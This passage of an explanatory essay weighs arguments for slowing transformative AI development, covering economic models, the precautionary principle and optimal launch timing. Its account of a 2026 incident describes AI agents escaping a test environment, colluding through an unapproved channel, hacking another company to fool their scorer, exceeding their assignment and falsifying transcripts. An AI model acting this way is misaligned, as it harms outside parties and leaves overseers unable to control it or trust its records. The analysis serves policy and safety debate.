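# Careful Development of Transformative AI: The Case for Caution and What It Asks of Developers and the Public

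## What is transformative AI, and what does careful development mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it while giving the background to a plan by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to prioritise the potential risks of advanced AI. "Careful development" has no agreed definition. People who call for it want developers to take the time to test a system, correct its faults and consult the public before they build a more capable one. Critics reply that delay also harms people, and that careless developers may simply overtake careful ones.

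### A definition by impact

Karnofsky began by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything in AI could compare. Under his rough definition, AI counts as transformative if it brings about a transition on the scale of those two revolutions. Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of these ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
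- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, follows the usual practice of defining transformative AI by its effects and neighbouring terms by abilities. The longer definition blurs that distinction, because an AI able to do most paid work for what a human would be paid would meet that definition before any employer had used the system.

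Readers tend to underestimate the scale of the industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars. The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser added that developments may fix the outcome of such a change long before anyone feels it, as the course of the industrial revolution was perhaps settled by 1810. Precautions may therefore need to be in place before the effects are felt.

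The definition is still vague in borderline cases. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), widespread surveillance, already possible for anyone with enough money, may permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, yet fall far short of an industrial revolution. Someone else could reasonably call that transformative. This vagueness would undermine a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, but it matters less when discussing precautions, because the reasons for taking them grow with the size of the change rather than beginning at a threshold.

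Two other terms name levels of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. Either would probably be transformative, but Karnofsky stressed that a system could be transformative without being either. For example, a system that was superb at generating and testing scientific hypotheses but mediocre at everything else might speed up technological progress enough to qualify. Some later writers use "transformative" more narrowly. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, used it to mean AI that could replace a human in any job that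 can be done remotely, including AI research. That definition is close to AGI and would exclude the system that excels only at science.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Bengio and colleagues describe how these models are built. Developers first gather and filter an enormous body of text, images and other data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this stage, the model learns patterns from the data as an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. They then connect it to tools, filters and an interface.

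Deployment can begin inside the company, where staff may use a model for months while outsiders know little about it. If the company then releases the model, it can offer access through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and withdraw the service. It can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, but then it cannot recall them.

Engineers never write the model's behaviour line by line, which is why alignment is a problem. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend and behave as they intend. Training can fail to achieve this in more than one way. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, feedback from human judges made a model better at convincing them that its answers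 were right, but no more of its answers were right. A system can be aligned in this sense even if its developers' goals are bad, so some people use the word more broadly, to mean agreement with the values of users or of society.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build better successors with little or no human direction. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The idea remained a thought experiment for decades. Then Anthropic disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. People still chose which problems to work on, and the company said that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Scientific American's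 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about the announcement.

Evidence on AI's abilities quickly goes out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, working from material published before December 2025, still listed independent multi-day projects and mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not do. In June Anthropic reported that the length of task models can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need, had been doubling roughly every four months. The independent evaluator METR, which runs the tests behind that measure, put the company's Mythos Preview model at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic had also given a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers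 had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI model, though the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower. By Anthropic's own account, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still fell well short of them in judging which goals to pursue.

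### The harms at issue

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Karnofsky's scenario in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes) shows how this could happen without anyone being obviously reckless. A company catches its systems faking data or stealing money, and trains them against it. The company then records fewer incidents, but this would happen whether the training had made the systems honest or better at avoiding detection. The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that events will take this course. There has been at least one partial precedent. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its own AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet and breached the systems of at least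 two other companies. This fell far short of permanent loss of control, but it did affect companies outside the lab.

People with bad intentions can misuse a capable AI system even if its alignment has not failed. The usual examples are fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In computer security, attackers and defenders can use the same ability. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. Defenders with early access used the model to look for such flaws before attackers could, and found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks. According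 to Anthropic, the hard part then became fixing them fast enough. Whether such a capability does more harm than good may depend on how much of a head start defenders get.

Social and political disruption can come from AI systems that work as intended and are used by people who mean no harm. Millions of workers could lose their bargaining power within a few years, or people could stop exercising judgement they have handed to machines. A government or company with a large lead in AI might also gain power that no election or court could check. Bengio and colleagues review evidence on jobs up to late 2025, which showed no effect on overall employment but some decline for early-career workers in exposed occupations. Economists disagree about what comes next. The worry is largely that AI will change society faster than political institutions can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei,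 who runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace, compares these institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Whether, how fast and how

The phrase "careful development" covers three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether anyone should build a given kind of system at all. The second is how fast the frontier should advance, if somebody is going to advance it. The third is how to build a system, which includes what tests a developer runs, what safeguards it adds, who gets access and who checks its work.

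Whether to build a kind of AI, how fast to build it, and how to build it are separate questions. A person can want superintelligence never to exist and still support developing medical AI at full speed. Someone else may want all of it built eventually, but over fifty years instead of five. A third person may oppose any slowdown and still insist on thorough testing before release. An objection to one kind of caution may also be weaker against another. The fact that a rival will press on regardless is a serious argument against slowing down unilaterally, but a weak one against running a cheap test. The answers do affect one another, since thorough tests take time, and if nobody can find a reliable way to align very capable systems, the question becomes whether to build them at all.

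A ban forbids a kind of system, either permanently or until those who imposed it decide otherwise, and it can leave the rest of AI unrestricted. A pause and pacing both control how fast frontier capabilities advance. A pause halts that advance for a fixed time or until a condition is met, while pacing slows it enough for safety work to keep up.

METR's measure makes the difference concrete. If it doubles every four months, the length of task that models can handle grows eightfold in a year. A pause would hold it where it stands. Pacing might let it double once a year. A ban on superintelligence would not touch the figure until developers came near the forbidden kind of system. (No government could set such a number directly. It would have to work through things it can count, such as chips or training runs.)

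A ban that lapses once scientists agree on safety can look much like a long pause, but the two have different defaults. After a pause, development resumes unless someone shows a reason to extend the halt, whereas under a ban it stays forbidden until someone makes the case for lifting it. Anthropic notes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The trigger can be a date or a finding. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes halts that begin when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and points out that earlier calls for a moratorium had no such link to test results. Pausing in response to a finding is much easier to agree to than stopping on a given day. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

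Public debate often confuses these terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use without changing the speed of development now.

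### A short chronology

In February 1975, Paul Berg, Maxine Singer and colleagues convened the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA in California. The Future of Life Institute held a meeting on beneficial AI at Asilomar in January 2017 and published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Governments met for AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in October 2025. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a warning about AI self-improvement, which Axios covered the same day in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Within days, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI issued a statement, reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, and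 Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind among its signatories. On September 6, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace".

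## Why should this technology be handled more cautiously than others?

Engineers have made most technologies, including boilers and aircraft, safer by building them, watching them fail and correcting the design. This method may not work for transformative AI, which is why it calls for more caution. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) write that advanced AI differs from other safety-critical technologies because it could act and develop ideas on its own, progress explosively, behave adversarially and cause irreversible damage. Unlike a boiler, an AI system might try to get around its safeguards. Not all of these traits are unique to AI, since an engineered virus could also spread beyond recall, so the claim is only that AI needs more caution than most technologies.

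### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause would be impossible to undo.
2. Trial and error fails where the first serious error may be the last.
3. AI's capabilities are advancing faster than institutions and safety research can adapt.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of what goes wrong.

Irreversible harm from AI ranges from human extinction and permanent loss of control over AI systems to much milder cases. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools that come to depend on language models and may be unable to give them up even if it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. The mild cases are easy to believe, but only the extreme ones would justify extraordinary caution. Those are forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues concede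 that researchers do not agree on exactly how such risks arise. Delay can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Developers have to rely mostly on trial and error because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody understands the inner workings of large models well enough to check them in any other way. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. An advanced system might also behave differently when it is being tested. Still, the argument against relying on trial and error applies only to errors that nobody survives or recovers from. If smaller failures come first and resemble the large one, developers can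 learn from them. Whether such failures will come first is probably the most important disagreement in this part of the debate. Even if they do, they could mislead developers, as in Karnofsky's scenario of a company whose recorded incidents fall for the wrong reason.

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1–3% of publications on AI concerned safety. They compared this with climate change, which governments took decades to acknowledge and confront. The publication figure measures effort, and a small field might still solve its problems. AI can also speed up safety research, as the Claude agents did when they worked on supervising stronger models. But it can do little to speed up legislatures or courts. Amodei believes the gap is now widening. By his account, AI has advanced drastically faster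 since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors.

Like AI developers, polluters and banks do not bear all the harm they cause, so this problem does not set AI apart. It matters more for AI because the possible harm is larger. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once the damage could exceed that, the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. Companies do have their own reasons to avoid disasters, including protecting their reputations and avoiding the delays a serious failure would cause. These reasons lead them to account for some of the harm to others, but how much is disputed.

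Someone could accept all four premises and still want to continue development without delay. If nobody used the extra time to learn or prepare, a delay would postpone the risk without reducing it.

### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a technology will yield a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. The expected value of acting now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. This is more than zero, so a decision-maker who had to choose today and cared only about the average result would go ahead.

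Now suppose that waiting for one period would reveal whether the technology is safe or dangerous, but would reduce the gain from 100 to 90. The decision-maker would then launch it only if it is safe, gaining 90, and would otherwise get nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, nearly twice that of acting now.

The answer changes if either the harm or the learning is smaller:

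| Loss if dangerous | What waiting reveals | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Whether the technology is safe | 45 | 85.5 |
| 50 | Whether the technology is safe | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| 1,000 | Nothing | 45 | 35.5 |

If the loss is only 50, it is better to launch and accept occasional failures. If the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting, they take the same risk for a smaller gain. Caution is therefore justified only if the potential harm is grave and waiting would teach us something useful. People who argue about AI often try to show that the harm would be grave but assume that we would learn from waiting.

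Waiting can be better than acting now even if the learning is imperfect. If a test never misclassifies a safe technology but catches a dangerous one only a quarter of the time, waiting for it is worth 48, slightly more than acting now. Waiting is the better choice as long as the test catches more than 19% of dangerous cases. Even with perfect learning, though, acting now is better if the possible loss is below 190. The example also assumes that the loss is permanent. If the decision-maker could launch, notice the danger and withdraw with little loss, acting now would be the quickest way to learn and the one with the smallest loss.

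Whether a delay would teach anything depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, in his view, show plenty of what can go wrong, so an extra year or two would now be worth a great deal. His company's models are among those he would slow down, though he also wants the slowdown coordinated so that his company does not lose commercially. (How long to wait is a further question, which models of the best launch date address.)

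### Economic models of caution

A society can let some industries use a new technology while others wait. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the quality of the technology, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused.

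Society learns by waiting, and no news is good news. Let μ be the probability that a disaster lies ahead and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it does. As long as nothing happens, the probability falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In the paper's example, the probability that the new technology will ever cause a disaster, μ, starts at 20%. The arrival rate, λ, is 0.05 a year, so a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path takes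 about 40 years to reach the whole economy.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the best adoption path takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption for two reasons. The possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and when benefits are growing quickly, most of their value lies in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it. This result depends on the possible damage being large. In sectors where it is smaller than the output the new technology would produce, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

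In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they count only their own share of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until the risk has fallen far enough.

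The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, which was 10%, and doubled it to allow for lesser misuses. They assumed that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. They also assumed that society is neutral about risk and learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour experiments in a few sectors. They also acknowledge that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

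The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The results therefore support a slow spread of AI through the economy, but they do not show that developers should slow the development of the most advanced systems. Waiting to adopt the technology does little harm in the model partly because the technology keeps improving in the meantime, and a pause in development would stop that improvement.

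*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and can never scale it back down. The company learns by doing, because wider use or further development reveals effects, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks an irreversible mistake, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The company is also more willing to take risks than society would be, either because it bears less of the harm or because it captures more of the gain. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know what the company will learn or exactly how far its interests differ from society's.

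Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. This guarantees society a result at least as good as the regulator could achieve alone. If the company goes all the way to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it has found a reason for restraint, and because the company is more willing to take risks than society, any reason strong enough to stop it is good enough for society too. No policy can guarantee a better result, because the company might know nothing more than the regulator does. They also prove that, if there is a finite number of levels to choose from, this is the only policy that both provides this guarantee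 and would never give the regulator cause to abandon it later.

This argument would fail if the company were more cautious than society, because its restraint might then waste real benefits. The model also includes only one company, whose progress the regulator can see and limit, and no foreign rivals. The guarantee concerns the worst case, and another policy might do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim to know where the limit should be set. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because the more powerful systems that followed had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

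### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and environmental campaigners argued about similar choices long before economists modelled AI. The precautionary principle has many versions, and its critics usually attack one that its more careful defenders do not hold.

The weak form of the principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Almost nobody objects to this, but it doesn't specify how much precaution to take. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, took that position on threats to health and the environment. The 2023 open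 letter on AI, quoted by Koh and Sanguanmoo, came close to it in saying that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive".

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves, because they carry risks too. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market for further tests, some patients may die without it. If a country gives up nuclear power, it may burn more coal. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually the ones that come easily to mind. The objection applies to AI as well, since a pause could leave diseases uncured or let a less careful developer take the lead, and nobody can prove beforehand that it won't.

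One reply restricts the precautionary principle to special conditions. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should avoid the worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what they can secure anyway, and face outcomes they could not accept. The first and third conditions fit the extreme risks from AI fairly well. The second is doubtful, because someone with a fatal illness cares a great deal about the gains. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) instead requires precautions to be proportionate. Among other things, this means that the same version of the principle cannot both recommend a measure and condemn it for its side effects. If the evidence that a pause would cause a catastrophe is as good as the evidence that it would prevent one, the principle does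 not support the pause.

Sunstein himself accepted narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. He justified the one for irreversible harms partly by option value, the idea that it can be worth giving something up to keep future choices open. Narrowing the principle like this seems the best way to save it, but it removes the shortcut that made the strong form attractive, because somebody still has to compare the harm with what would be lost by delaying and estimate what we would learn by waiting.

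### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The breakout that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened while the company was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

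OpenAI let outside investigators look into the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

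The agents had quickly worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the effort was unnecessary even for cheating.

The direct harm was small. Agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, along with credentials to some of its systems, and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products. Amodei agrees that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

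The incident is uneven evidence for the premises. It does not directly support the claim about irreversible harm, since both companies recovered. Trial and error also worked to some extent, as OpenAI delayed training runs, locked away the model's weights and tightened its safeguards. But the company had missed earlier chances to learn. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, yet the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand what had been happening, and testing resumed. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were only trying out the method, but developers cannot learn from an error if the record of it is false.

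The third premise has stronger support, at least regarding safeguards. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, and the company connected the two events a day later. Part of the harm also fell on a company that had no say in the tests, as one would expect if the fourth premise is true.

The unusual conditions limit how far we can generalise from this incident. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, set some impossible tasks and allowed the agents an enormous amount of computation. The outside investigation was also narrow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They had so much material that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reported in *Brief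 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The incident therefore shows agents pursuing a test score by forbidden means, but it does not show them trying to take power.

METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot". Amodei worries that, within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That depends on capability growing faster than the safeguards, which sceptics of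 the third premise would dispute. One incident cannot settle that dispute, but this one makes it harder to maintain that developers would easily notice and contain this kind of behaviour.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the case for exceptional caution starts from a mistaken picture of how technology changes the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They have had to keep explaining the misleading word "normal", which does not mean mundane or predictable (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*). They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

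They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and the changes in habits that people and organisations make to use those products. A better model can appear overnight, but the later stages are slow. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These survey figures are now old, so the argument depends more on the historical comparison.

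The essay finds that adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators hold back. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could safely put thousands of unproven ones on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for such delays. Developers must wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

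If this is right, the outside world already imposes something like the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Their 40 to 60 years is close to the time electricity took. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning a society that can absorb harm and recover from it, to restraint in developing AI. They still want regulation where AI has serious consequences. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In the worked example, launching at once would be the better choice if resilience could reduce the loss from 1,000 to below 190.

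Critics reply that the comparison no longer holds if AI becomes far more capable than people. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, argues that the essay fails to account for the changes superintelligence may bring, and suggests that it may be popular because people want it to be true. Even if so, that would not show that the essay is wrong. The Hugging Face incident raises a more specific difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters much less. Yet the model most responsible for the attack was still in the laboratory. It had no customers, and it could cause harm without any hospital or factory reorganising itself to use it. Slow adoption gives people less protection against a system that gets out during testing than against a product they can decline to use.

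A defender of the essay could answer that this was an ordinary security failure and that the usual remedies, better isolation and monitoring, apply. That answer is reasonable for an incident of this size, but it is less reassuring if the agents' abilities improve faster than the isolation does.

Narayanan (2026) allows for such a case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, but was not worried about one. Over about two years, models from three leading companies had become far more accurate, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing safely, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan expected the slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around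 AI, to take decades, and it had hardly begun even in software engineering.

In a note that September, Narayanan again saw no intelligence explosion close at hand, but he called full recursive self-improvement the point at which human control could break down. He argued that people do not need to approve every step an AI system takes, as long as they can oversee the process at enough points. A closed loop in which AI builds its successor would remove those points. He considered such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used in training.

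This brings Narayanan close to Anthropic, which warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. It also brings him close to OpenAI, and he welcomed its statement against pursuing full self-improvement until it can be done safely. They still disagree about how near it is. Narayanan expects that even when AI can do every task that people can clearly specify, they will remain a bottleneck, because the work that connects those tasks is hard to define. Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement has already begun across the industry.

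## How long is it worth waiting for more safety?

Even a delay that teaches developers how to make AI safer has to end at some point, because people keep dying while it lasts. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from this point in the most fully developed argument against a long delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The more common comparison, to Russian roulette, leaves out the deaths that would happen without superintelligence.

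The argument surprised people who knew Bostrom's earlier work, which helped establish human extinction as a subject of research and put safety well ahead of speed. The difference comes from whose interests he counts. The 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view throughout, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Possible future people also count on the impersonal view, so extinction would be a far greater loss. The paper leaves that view for later work.

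### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

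Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life were also twice as good afterwards, it would be 67%. Even the lowest of these figures is far above the one-in-ten risk that some opponents of AI development consider wildly irresponsible.

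The 97% figure assumes that the only alternative is never building transformative AI. Waiting for a safer attempt may also be an option, just as a patient facing an operation with those odds would first ask whether a better surgeon might be available next year.

### The best launch date

Bostrom therefore lets the decision-maker wait while safety research reduces the risk. Before the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch, the rate drops to m₁, or 1/1,400. The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks steadily, so that a launch at time t carries a risk of P(t) = p₀e^(−rt). The life expectancy of someone alive today is then

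E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Each year of waiting improves the odds of success but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

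P(t) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below this threshold, the best time to launch is now. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. The threshold is then 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months, while one that starts at 50% takes more than nine years.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
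|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but its own formula gives 31.4.)

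A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and if progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. So even if launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best choice is to launch immediately when research removes only 1% of that risk each year.

These waits are too short, even for someone who accepts the ethics, because they assume a constant death rate of 2.5%. That rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. Out of about 8.2 billion people, it would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The actual rate is about 0.75%. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, putting that rate into the same formula raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years.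 The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still far longer than eight months.

### Impatience, quality of life and aversion to risk

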